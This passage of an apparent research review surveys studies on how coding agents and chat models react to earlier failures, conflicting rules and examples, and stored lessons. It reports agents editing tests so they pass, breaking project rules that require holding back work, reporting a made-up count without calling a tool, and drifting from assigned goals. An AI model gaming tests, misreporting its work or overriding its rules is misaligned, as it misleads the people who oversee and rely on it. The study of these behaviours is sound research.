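If the harness clears the context before each attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p₀)^K. Under these assumptions, this is higher than the chance without clearing whenever p₁ is lower than p₀ and K is greater than 1.

Yang applies the formula to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of benchmark tasks on its first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If each attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, the agent should have solved 98.6% within three. To explain the gap, Yang calculates that p₁, the chance of success after a failed attempt, must be only 11.3%, and estimates that each step is about seven times as likely to fail after such a failure.

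This is weak evidence that old failures cause new ones. The formula has one free number, p₁, and Yang chose it to match one result, so the close fit was guaranteed. Two other agents in the paper began every retry with a fresh context and fell even further short of the prediction. One should have solved 86.7% of its tasks in five attempts but solved 49.5%, and the other should have solved 79.0% but solved 44.1%. Yang attributes these gaps to differences in task difficulty, since an agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again. The same could be true of the first agent. If it can solve about three quarters of the tasks and has little chance on the rest, retries will add only a few percentage points even when earlier failures do no harm.

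Yang's conclusion can still be right under its assumptions, and it doesn't contradict the 80% repeat rate Gumaan found after deletion. The formula assumes that each clean attempt is a new draw with the original chance of success. That is reasonable when the harness samples from the probable tokens at random, as many do. But greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a clean retry of the same step produces the same failure.

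Even with random choice, clearing the context restores whatever tendency caused the error. If an agent makes the mistake 90% of the time from a clean start, three independent clean attempts will include one without the mistake only 27% of the time. Gumaan concludes that the context should change after a failure but should not include the failed action.

Starting over with a short note about the failure would satisfy both arguments. In the shipping example, the harness could discard the transcript containing the edit from 12 to 10 and start the agent again with the note "An earlier attempt changed the expected price, and the shop still undercharged its customers." This seems like the sensible default, but neither study tested it on a modern coding agent.

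### Larger models

Gumaan's models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters (individual weights), far fewer than the models behind most coding agents. Within each family tested at more than one size, the larger model showed a weaker effect, mainly because it copied less. A line fitted to all six results puts the effect at zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, so Gumaan is right not to treat it as a prediction.

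The measurement takes only a few hundred calculations per model, so anyone with the hardware could repeat it on a large open-weight model. The closest results for larger models are accuracy scores or counts of repeated actions, and they are mixed.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a deliberately simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model receives a list of words, each with a number. In every turn it gets one word and adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

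Three models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when their history contained no errors, and got worse as the share of errors rose. Larger models were no less affected. But Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they were trained with reinforcement learning, or because the harness removed their earlier reasoning from the context. The history never marked the wrong answers as wrong, so this experiment tests the effect of exposure to errors, not of error messages.

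In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to that of an agent that tries again. They gave 11 reasoning models an incorrect solution to a problem, asked them to check it, and then had them solve the same problem. The solutions came from real attempts by language models. The average results on 60 hard competition math problems were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy with no earlier solution | Accuracy after one wrong solution |
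|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

The strongest models lost little, and nothing on some problem sets, while the smaller open models lost a great deal. The strongest models tested are no longer the newest, so the effect on current models may be smaller still. The researchers chose problems on which some models had both succeeded and failed, and easier problems would probably show smaller losses.

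Cheng and colleagues also tried telling the models that the solution was wrong and that they shouldn't copy it. Accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks. This agrees with Gumaan's finding that the label has less effect than the text it's attached to.

The models copied parts of wrong answers as well as whole ones. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. After seeing a wrong solution, the models wrote trees that were closer to it than the ones they wrote from scratch, and they usually reused part of its structure.

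Recognising the error helped some models but not others. When Nemotron models correctly identified the earlier solution as wrong, they recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than when they weren't shown it. GPT-OSS-20B often identified the error too, but still did badly. That model, at least, has trouble starting over, not just identifying the mistake.

One remedy in the study resembles Gumaan's description of the failure. The model first writes a general strategy without seeing the earlier solution, then keeps only the correct and useful steps of that solution. On a set of difficult science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 17% to 44%, close to the 47% it scored with no earlier solution. But the method at least doubles the computation, and it worked less well on some other tasks. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error also helped, but the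 model then made less use of correct earlier solutions.

Usually solving a problem doesn't always protect a model from the effect of earlier wrong answers either. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solve each problem with and without wrong answers earlier in the conversation. On a spatial puzzle, GPT-4.1's success rate without wrong answers barely predicted its success rate after two of them (correlation 0.13). The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these two models tended to do better on the puzzles they had solved more often without wrong answers. The correlations don't measure how much accuracy fell.

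None of these experiments involved tool calls, which is where agents get stuck in loops. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) counted the tasks in which an agent made the same call with identical arguments at least twice. On a set of questions that required several searches, Gemini 3 Flash did so in 45.5% of tasks and GPT-5 mini in 39.5%, while GPT-4.1 mini and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters did so in fewer than 1%. Loops are not confined to tiny models, and here the two models built for reasoning had more of them.

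These agents planned one step at a time. In another version, the agent planned the whole task at the start and replanned all the remaining steps if a call failed. Repeat rates fell to 5.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and 6.3% for GPT-5 mini, even though the failed calls were still in the context. Otani and colleagues suggest that planning all the way to the goal makes a model reconsider its approach. The model also had fewer chances to repeat itself, because it didn't choose its next step anew after every call.

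The study had no version that hid the failures, so it can't show whether the records caused the loops. A repeated search may not be a mistake, because the search tool was run by a language model and might have given a different answer the second time. But the drop suggests that, in larger models, a harness can prevent many repeats by changing what it prompts the model for, without removing the failed call.

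### Wrong answers as worked examples

In the experiments above, the failure usually came from the same problem the model then had to solve. Before a model starts work, developers can also show it mistakes from other problems, along with their corrections.

*In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) introduced LEAP, an early method of this kind. It starts from a few problems with known answers, usually three. The model attempts each problem 15 times, with some randomness so that it makes mistakes. It then compares each wrong attempt with the right answer and writes a principle that would have prevented the error. In one version, the model condenses these principles into about five general ones. For new questions, the prompt contains the original correct examples and the principles, but not the wrong attempts.

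One principle, for instance, is to keep full precision during a calculation and round only at the end. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, LEAP raised GPT-4's accuracy from 72.1% to 79.6%. On HotpotQA, where the model must combine several facts, accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.7%. The gains in mathematics were much smaller, from 93.6% to 94.2% on the school problems of GSM8K and from 63.5% to 64.5% on the harder problems of MATH.

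Results for other models were mixed. Gemini Pro got worse on HotpotQA, apparently because its principles were too specific to the examples they came from. Open-source models wrote useful principles but didn't follow them. All these models are now old, and the largest gain came from one model on one task, so LEAP is stronger evidence that the idea can work than that it usually works.

Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, asked whether the written explanations are needed at all. They gave seven models eight worked examples in one of three forms:

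- the question and the right answer
- the question, a wrong answer and the right answer
- the question, a wrong answer, an explanation of the error and the right answer

The models then worked on four sets of mathematics problems. They had to judge whether an answer or a single step was correct, repair a wrong answer, or solve a new problem. Showing wrong and right answers without explanations worked better than showing right answers alone in 85% of the combinations of model, problem set and task, and better than the version with explanations in 88%.

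The average gains were modest. The version without explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points over right answers alone when models repaired an answer, and by 1.6 points when they solved a new problem. The second comparison is fairer, because a prompt with only right answers contains no example of a wrong one and so is poor preparation for finding or repairing errors. There were also exceptions. Command R, one of the smaller models, solved 63.1% of the GSM8K problems after seeing only right answers, 60.5% after seeing both right and wrong answers, and 56.7% when explanations were added.

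The advantage didn't come just from a longer prompt. When the researchers increased the number of right-only examples from eight to 14, which made the prompts about equally long, the wrong-and-right pairs still did better in over 80% of cases.

The researchers also had four experts rate the explanations that the models wrote while judging answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average rating was 0.68 when the models had seen only right answers, 0.98 when they had seen wrong and right answers, and 1.01 when the examples included written explanations. The written explanations added little, evidently because the models could work out most of what was wrong by comparing the wrong and right answers.

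LEAP seems to show that written lessons help, while Alazraki and colleagues found that explanations are unnecessary or even harmful. But the two studies made different comparisons. In LEAP, Zhang and colleagues compared correct examples plus principles with correct examples alone, and never showed the model the wrong answers when it faced new questions. Alazraki and colleagues compared pairs of wrong and right answers with and without an explanation of each error. A general principle may help a model that sees only right answers, while an explanation may add nothing once the model can compare a wrong answer with a right one. Neither study tested this directly by comparing LEAP's principles with unexplained pairs on the same model and questions.

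The difference in tasks also matters. LEAP's largest gain was in reading comprehension, and its gains in mathematics were at most about one point for GPT-4. Alazraki and colleagues tested only mathematics, where the difference between a wrong calculation and a right one may need little explanation. In a subtler task, such as deciding whether a test or the code is at fault, the difference between a wrong answer and a right one could be harder to interpret.

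In more recent work, Cheng and colleagues varied the mix of right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Right solutions generally improved accuracy, but models could still struggle when wrong ones outnumbered them. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found that altering correct examples, without changing the task they illustrate, can substantially reduce accuracy, especially in smaller models and on harder tasks. The result of comparing right-only examples with right-wrong pairs may therefore depend partly on which examples the researchers chose.

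*Semantic Soft Bootstrapping* (2025) gives a model a right answer and a common wrong answer to the same problem, and prompts it to write a careful solution that warns against likely errors. Those solutions then become training material.

Studies of worked examples measure how many new questions a model gets right. They don't check whether the model avoids the particular error in the examples, so they are only indirect evidence that showing a model a past failure keeps it from repeating that failure.

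Still, two differences probably explain why wrong answers helped in the experiments by Alazraki and colleagues but did harm in Gumaan's test. In Gumaan's test, the model could reuse the failed call as its next action, and the context didn't contain the correct call. In the experiments by Alazraki and colleagues, the wrong answer belonged to a different question, so copying it would have been useless, and the right answer came straight after it.

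An agent that has just failed usually has no correct answer to compare with its wrong one. The record of the failure is most useful after somebody has repaired the shipping function, because the harness can then show the agent both the bad edit and the repair before it works on the next failing test.

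## Which does a model follow when a rule and examples conflict?

A coding agent usually receives a rule alongside examples, because its context also contains its own earlier actions and the files it has opened, which show how people solved earlier problems. In recent tests, coding agents nearly always followed a written rule even when existing code contradicted it. But chat models often abandoned an instruction after a run of earlier replies that broke it.

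### Two correct ways to return an identifier

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a small web service that tracks tasks and projects. It has six endpoints (addresses where other programs can create, update or list tasks and projects), each in its own file. The researchers asked coding agents to add a seventh endpoint that looks up a single task. The new endpoint can return the task's identifier as a number (1) or as text ("1"), and hidden tests accept both.

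The study used six such pairs of equally correct solutions. The solutions in other pairs differed in how they named fields, how they reported errors, or whether they put the response inside an outer wrapper called "data". The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol. Each agent ran 15 times in each condition it was tested on, for a total of 5,625 runs.

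The researchers first removed all six endpoints to see what the agents did with nothing to copy. All four agents favoured the same solution in each pair, in 359 of 360 runs. They returned identifiers as numbers, which is how the service stores them.

The researchers then restored the endpoints, all written the opposite way. The agents switched to match the existing code, again in 359 of 360 runs. The task description in this stage asked them to follow the existing code's conventions, so the result shows that their defaults are easy to override, but not that they would copy code unprompted.

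In the third stage, all the existing code favoured one solution and the researchers asked for the other. For identifiers, the existing endpoints returned numbers and the target was strings, which went against both the existing code and the agents' default. The written rule specified strings and included the sentence "This instruction takes precedence over the ID representations used by existing handlers." (A handler is the code behind an endpoint.) The code example was a snippet that converts the identifier to a string, with no statement that it took precedence. A run succeeded if the code passed the tests and used the target solution.

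| Agent and target | No guidance | Written rule | Code example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, string identifiers | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol, string identifiers | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6, "data" wrapper | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol, "data" wrapper | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Total | 0 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

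The total of 38 combines very different results from two agents. GPT-6 Sol followed the example every time, so the example worked as well as the rule for that agent. Sonnet 4.6 followed the example in only 8 of 30 runs. The rule's advantage in this experiment is that it worked on both agents.

Sonnet's 0 of 15 is odd because, in the second stage, the agent copied string identifiers from existing code in 10 of 15 runs, even though only one of the three task files used them. Perhaps it treated the snippet in the task description as an illustration, not as a request to depart from six existing files.

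The rule worked equally well in the task description and in the instruction file that the harness loads, with 60 successes out of 60 for each. The researchers also tested the rule in four open-source projects, but only for the "data" wrapper. Without the rule, none of 120 runs used the wrapper. With the rule in the instruction file, 117 of 120 used it and passed the tests.

### Where the examples are

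In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues also varied how many files used the less common solution, and which ones. They distinguished the three task files, which belong to the part of the service the agent is extending, from the three project files, which do the same job for a parallel part.

When all three task files used one solution and the project files used the other, the agents adopted the task files' solution in 347 of 360 runs (96%). When the researchers swapped the two solutions, the agents adopted the project files' solution in 13 of 360 runs (4%). All 13 exceptions in the first arrangement came from the two Claude agents and involved the "data" wrapper. The 13 exceptions in the second arrangement involved how to report errors and how to look up priority labels, and none came from Opus.

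In 45 of Sonnet's runs on identifiers, some project files used strings while every task file used numbers. The project files were in the agent's context every time, and it discussed the different format in 22 runs, but it still followed the task files. This was probably right, since a new task endpoint should match the other task endpoints.

Which files contained the examples also had a large effect on GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet, but no clear effect on Opus. When two of the three task files used string identifiers, GPT-6 Sol never used strings if those files were "create" and "update", and always did if they were "update" and "list". In a test of naming style, Sonnet followed a single example in the "list" file in 11 of 15 runs, but never followed two examples in the other two files. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the "list" file had so much influence. The reason may be that it was the closest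 match for the agent's new code, since looking up a task and listing tasks both read data without changing it.

This suggests that a failure record in the context helps only if the agent decides that it applies to the present task, and a bare record doesn't specify which tasks it applies to. If the harness shows the shipping-cost failure to an agent working on a failing test for sales tax, the agent may treat the record as Sonnet treated the project files, as visible but about another part of the program. A rule can include its scope, such as "This applies to every test in the repository."

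That is only an inference, because the study contained no failure records. All its examples were working code, which the agent could imitate. An agent reading a failure record must work out which feature of the failed attempt was the mistake, then avoid it. This seems harder, so the study may overstate how useful a failure record would be against contrary code. But a record also shows the damage that followed, which could persuade an agent more than an unexplained snippet would.

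### Form or stated priority?

The comparison between rule and example wasn't quite fair, because only the rule included a statement that it took priority over existing code. An agent might have followed the example just as often if told to prefer it.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) helps separate the two explanations. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specifies one convention and all the existing code follows another. In one project, the file specifies a simple print command for reporting messages, while the code uses a proper logging system. None of the files includes a rule that it takes priority over the code. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

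The agents followed the instruction file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. A rule therefore doesn't need to state its priority for agents to follow it over unanimous contrary examples. Claude Code introduces the file with a general statement that its instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior", but Codex adds no such statement and followed the file even more often.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) had already reported the same tendency. When a written standard and working code disagreed, agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even where this produced worse code. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the result agrees with the larger experiment.

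Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow existing code whenever code and documentation disagree. With that sentence added, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices. This is close to the missing comparison, since it sets examples with a stated priority (the code) against a rule without one (the documentation). The outcome seems to depend more on whether an instruction covers the conflict than on whether the guidance is a rule or an example. Rules still have a kind of advantage, because only an instruction can give an example priority.

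Xu and Wu attribute the result to training. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The model receives an instruction file as an instruction, but it receives code as the output of a file-reading tool. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because it never delivered the code as an instruction or the rule as tool output. It also can't be the full explanation, because in the study by Zhu and colleagues, the code example was in the task description, where instructions go, and Sonnet still ignored it in 22 of 30 runs.

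The new sentence may also have benefited from its position. Both tools put the user's own file ahead of the project's file in a single message. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested conflicts between written instructions on 14 open-weight models. Of the replies that followed either instruction, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages.

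In the same study, Laddha and colleagues numbered conflicting instructions by priority, but none of the models followed the ranking reliably. With its reasoning mode off, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters followed it only slightly more than half the time, while one with 27 billion did so about 94% of the time. The near-perfect results for stated priority come from stronger models making simple choices.

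### A rule can win when it shouldn't

Following the rule can be a mistake. The instruction files in Xu and Wu's projects were deliberately out of date, as many real ones are. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the outdated file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80. Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of them. It never rewrote existing code when the added sentence gave the code priority.

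If a team writes a rule after every mistake, some rules will likely become outdated as the code changes. The agent may keep following an outdated rule even when correct examples surround it. A failure record is less likely to cause this problem because it describes a past event and doesn't tell the agent what to do now.

All these experiments tested conventions that the agent lost nothing by following. A rule against editing tests, by contrast, removes the easiest way to finish the task. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) studied rules that open-source projects set for AI-written contributions. Agents followed rules that added a step, such as disclosure or verification, but not rules that required them to hold back or undo work. They broke these rules even when given the exact clause. The success rate of 59 in 60 therefore can't be assumed to hold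 for rules that make it harder for an agent to get a test to pass.

### When the examples are the model's own replies

Examples influence a model much more when they look like its own behaviour. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave 13 models an instruction at the start of a conversation, such as to answer every question with "USA". They then wrote between 1 and 50 replies in the model's name that broke the instruction, for example by answering "EU" each time. Finally, they asked a new question and let the model answer.

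Some instructions required the same fixed words every time, and others required a varied reply, such as a translation into Russian when the earlier replies were in French. The table gives the average rate at which models followed the instruction across all the conversation lengths tested, and the first length at which they followed it at most 50% of the time.

| Model | Fixed words: followed instruction | Contrary replies needed | Varied replies: followed instruction | Contrary replies needed |
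|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | more than 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 7 | 43% | 12 |

The models generally resisted longer when replies varied. Follow-up tests on three models suggest that the variety itself was the reason. Models resisted fairly well when they had to ignore the question and write a few sentences on a set topic, but did worse when they had to read each question and classify it in a single word. This fits the copying that Gumaan measured after failed tool calls, because identical replies are the easiest to copy. An agent's actions are usually more varied than fifty repetitions of "EU", so the fixed-word results probably exaggerate the danger for agents.

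Reasoning before answering also helped. With varied replies, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 57% of the time without reasoning and 92% with it, and Hermes-4 70B's rate rose from 4% to 60%. Some of Hermes's written reasoning shows why it still failed. In one case, the reasoning ended with a plan to answer "USA", but the model then wrote "EU". In another, the instruction was to reply in Russian, the 43 earlier replies were in French, and the model's reasoning was that the user must have wanted French all along.

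This second conclusion has some basis, since a user who asks for Russian, gets French 43 times and never objects has given some evidence of being content with French. Models may therefore follow the pattern partly because they copy it and partly because they reinterpret the instruction.

If so, telling the model where the replies came from should help. Camassa and Shiller tried this with six models, explaining the planted replies in the instruction and telling the model to take care to follow the original instruction afterwards. Five of the six improved, with Gemma-3 12B rising from 14% to 54%, but Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. With only 15 trials for each conversation length, the average gain of 8 points could be due to chance.

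The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-word instructions 87% of the time when they agreed with its training, as with "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", and 6% of the time when they contradicted it. A rule that corrects a repeated error also goes against the model's default, so the model may stop following it sooner than other rules.

### Drift in agents

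There is less evidence of the same drift in working agents. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave four models the role of a fund manager with a goal such as reducing emissions. The instructions told the agent to pursue a different goal, such as raising profits, for a while before returning to the original one. All four strayed further from the original goal after spending longer on the temporary one, though these models are now old. In a related test, where emails and news articles pushed the agents toward the other goal, a firmer prompt that told them to ignore it significantly reduced the drift.

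*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) reports a small pilot on an agent that searches for travel awards. The developers began a session with an example reply that gave a count and a table of results without showing a search. When the user then asked to filter the results, the agent made up a new count without calling the filter tool in all five runs, despite a strengthened prohibition against this in the system prompt. When the example reply showed a tool call, the agent used the tool in all five runs, with or without the stronger prohibition. The pilot covered one route and one model, so it shows that an example can override a direct prohibition, but not how often this happens.

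A single contradictory sentence can sometimes override an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to treat one word as if it meant another. The model mostly complied, but its predictions reversed after one later sentence used the words in a way that contradicted the instruction. The same sentence had almost no effect when the model had not been given the instruction. The experiment covers one fairly small model and an unusual task, but it suggests that models can use later examples as evidence of what an earlier instruction meant.

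### One bad example among good ones

Sometimes a model has to infer the rule from examples. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four small models a few calculations in which a symbol stood for an unknown operation, such as addition. Each model had to work out the operation and apply it to a new case. The researchers then changed the answer in one example so that it fitted a different operation, such as multiplication.

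Across this task and a similar one with invented words, the single bad example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points and by as much as 58. Accuracy fell even with seven good examples alongside the bad one. When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer used the bad example's operation 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. The size of the drop also depended on where the bad example came in the list.

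Measurements inside the models showed traces of both operations in the middle layers, and a clear prediction formed only near the final layer. The models had evidently represented the majority's rule but sometimes did not apply it. They had at most 8 billion parameters, and Jiao and colleagues chose tasks where prior knowledge did not help. A strong coding agent has already learned a lot about when to edit a test, so one bad example should mislead it less. Still, an unlabelled failure record among good examples could lead a model to repeat the mistake it documents. Alazraki and colleagues avoided this by following each wrong answer with the right one.

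### When each side wins

The coding studies and the conversation studies differ in several ways. To follow the rule, the coding agents had to go against files that other people had written, while the chat models had to go against replies that appeared to be their own. The coding agents also met the conflict in a fresh session, whereas the chat models read their instruction once and then up to 50 contrary exchanges before the final question. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

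A capable agent is likely to follow a written rule over conflicting examples when the rule is given as an instruction, covers the choice at hand and takes little effort to follow. Stating that the rule overrides existing code makes this more likely. An agent is likely to follow the examples when no rule covers the choice and they come from the code closest to the task, or when it is instructed to prefer them. A model can also follow examples over a clear rule if they are a long, uniform run of its own replies, especially when it doesn't reason before it answers.

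In the shipping project, then, the agent is more likely to break the rule "Do not change tests to make them pass" because of its own test edits earlier in the session than because of old ones in the repository. If it has already changed five tests and nobody has objected, its context contains five examples of the forbidden behaviour and one line against it. As with a failed tool call, starting a new session with a short note about the mistakes should help.

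## Should later sessions be given raw failure records or distilled lessons?

A harness can help later sessions avoid an earlier mistake by saving the trajectory, the full sequence of the agent's actions and the results it saw on one task. Alternatively, a model can read the trajectory and write a lesson, a general statement of what to do or avoid, which the harness saves instead. When a later task begins, the harness retrieves a few saved trajectories or lessons and adds them to the context. A developer could also use them for training.

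Distilled lessons seem to carry over better than raw records to unfamiliar kinds of task. On tasks similar to the old ones, agents in one large comparison did better with raw trajectories than with stored lessons. They did best with lessons that a model wrote from the trajectories for each new task. There is much less evidence that any of these methods stops a known error from coming back.

### From a failed run to a rule

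In Reflexion, an early method of this kind from 2023, an agent that failed a task wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and read it before trying the same task again. ExpeL, published in 2024, carried lessons over to other tasks. A model compared failed and successful attempts at training tasks and drew general rules from them, much as LEAP did with worked examples.

A lesson written this way may be wrong or useless. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RIMRULE*, therefore test each one before keeping it. Their pipeline is for agents that call tools, and it works as follows:

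1. The agent attempts a set of training questions, and the harness keeps the trace of every failure.
2. A model compares each failed trace with a correct trace for the same question. It looks for the root cause and ignores later errors that merely followed from it.
3. The model explains the mistake, then strips out the names and details that belong only to this question.
4. It writes an if-then rule and labels the mistake as a bad breakdown of the task, a wrong choice of tool or a wrong argument.
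5. The harness adds the rule to the context and runs the same question again. It keeps the rule only if the agent does better. If the rule fixes only part of the problem, the model proposes more rules.

For one question, the agent had to count the letters, excluding the first and last, in the first name of Viacheslav I of Kiev's maternal grandfather. It queried a tool for the maternal grandfather directly and got the error "no data found". The resulting rule was that the agent should first look up the relationships in between, such as the mother and then her father, when a question involves a specific family relationship. The rule doesn't mention Viacheslav or Kiev, so it can apply to any family tree.

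In the shipping example, the failed trace shows the agent changing 12 to 10 in the test, and the correct trace shows it repairing the function. A model that compared the two might write, "If a test fails, find out whether the code or the test is wrong before changing either." The harness would then rerun the original task with this rule. It would have to check more than whether the tests pass, because a rule that led to hard-coding would also make them pass.

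These steps produce many overlapping rules. To trim them, Gao and colleagues translate each rule into a fixed symbolic form and then look for the set of rules *H* with the lowest total cost:

cost(H) = α × (total length of the rules) − [k log(k/n) + (n − k) log(1 − k/n)]

Here *n* is the number of recorded failures, *k* is the number that the rules repair, and α sets how heavily length counts. The program repeatedly tries deleting a rule or widening it from one tool to a whole category of tools, and keeps any change that lowers the formula's value. The second part of the formula has the same value whether the rules repair 80 failures out of 100 or only 20, because it measures how predictable the outcomes are, not how good they are. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that repairing nothing would minimise this part, and they rely on starting from a set of rules that already works well.

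The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on two tests of tool use. The last column is for a version that retrieved similar examples from the training set instead of rules.

| Test questions | No rules | Rules before trimming | Rules after trimming | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHop, random sample | 26.5% | 27.6% | 31.1% | 29.9% |
| ToolHop, unseen tools | 35.1% | 42.1% | 43.1% | 37.9% |
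| BFCL, random sample | 50.1% | 54.8% | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| BFCL, unseen tools | 45.0% | 47.6% | 48.5% | 46.6% |

The rules helped on tools that didn't appear in training, so they had captured something general. They also beat the retrieved examples in every comparison, but the largest gap, on ToolHop's unseen tools, was fewer than three of 51 questions. The examples were ordinary training examples, so these results don't compare rules with failure records.

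Trimming the rules by their effect on recorded failures worked better than asking a model to merge them using its own judgement. With the merged rules, accuracy on the random samples was 27.5% for ToolHop and 52.1% for BFCL, and the BFCL figure was lower than with no trimming at all.

Many teams couldn't use this pipeline as it stands, because it needs a correct trace for every failure. The test in step 5 is still worth copying, because it directly checks whether the error recurs on the original case. It needs only a way to rerun the task and reliably judge the result.

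### Do failures add anything to successes?

A memory store could hold only successful runs, on the theory that an agent learns more from seeing what works. *REASONINGBANK* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on web tasks.

Their agent works through a stream of tasks without knowing the correct answers. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. A model then writes a few lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. It draws strategies from successes and warnings from failures. The harness adds the lessons to the store and retrieves the most relevant ones for the next task.

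The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare this system with two others on the shopping tasks of the WebArena benchmark. One stores raw trajectories, and the other stores workflows, which are reusable sequences of steps. With no memory, the agent completed 39.0% of the tasks.

| What the store held | From successes only | From successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectories | 40.6% | 41.7% |
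| Workflows | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Lessons | 46.5% | 49.7% |

Failures helped when a model turned them into lessons, but made little difference or did harm in the other two forms. This fits the earlier finding that models tend to copy a failed action they can see. However, the percentages imply 187 tasks, so adding failures to the lessons gained about six tasks, and adding them to the workflows lost about four. Either difference could be due to chance. In addition, the other two systems were designed only for successes, so they had no special way to handle failures.

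Lessons from successes account for 7.5 of the 10.7 points of improvement. *More Memory, Worse Agents* reports a related result from versions of a Qwen3-Coder-Next agent that each always received one kind of guidance. The best kind was a plan on household tasks and a set of action patterns on shopping tasks, both drawn from successful runs. Guidance drawn from failures was not the best on either, even though the model that wrote it could also see one successful run for contrast. A success shows at least one way that works, while a warning rules out one wrong action and may leave many others open.

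The judge in Ouyang and colleagues' system labelled only 72.7% of runs correctly on the shopping tasks. To test how much this mattered, the researchers took the true outcomes and flipped some of them. Results were similar when 70% to 90% of the labels were right, and best when all of them were. A moderate number of mislabelled runs therefore did little harm, at least in a single pass through the tasks.

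### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested which form of memory is most useful when the old tasks differ in kind from the new one. They ran a coding agent on six benchmarks, ranging from short programming puzzles to machine learning research. At the start of each task, the agent received three memories, all from the other five benchmarks.

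The memories came in four forms. A trajectory held the agent's commands and their results. A workflow kept only the commands worth reusing. A summary described the task, what the agent did and why it succeeded or failed. An insight was a general lesson that left out particular files and details. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The task counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

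| Memory | Tasks solved | Out of 491 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 257 |
| Trajectories | 53.4% | 262 |
| Workflows | 53.8% | 264 |
| Summaries | 54.6% | 268 |
| Insights | 56.0% | 275 |

More general memories gave better results, but the differences are small. Agents given insights solved 13 more tasks than agents given trajectories, and 18 more than agents with no memory. Seven of those 18 came from one benchmark, where agents try to reproduce results from astrophysics papers. On the machine learning benchmark, the reported gain of 8.3 points is one task out of 12. If only a single attempt counts, the order of the four forms stays the same, but insights beat no memory by only 1.9 points.

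A second test supports the explanation that the insights help because they are general. The researchers had a model guess which task each insight came from, then compared the insights it matched correctly to their tasks with the rest. The less recognisable ones did better, but by only 1.1 points.

The agents mostly gained working habits, such as making small edits and writing a quick test when none exists. A model that classified the cases attributed only 5.5% of the benefit to a specific algorithm or programming method. Details in raw trajectories could mislead the agent. One stored trajectory contained a command that a newer version of a software library no longer accepted, along with the resulting error message. An agent that used this trajectory as a reference also got an error.

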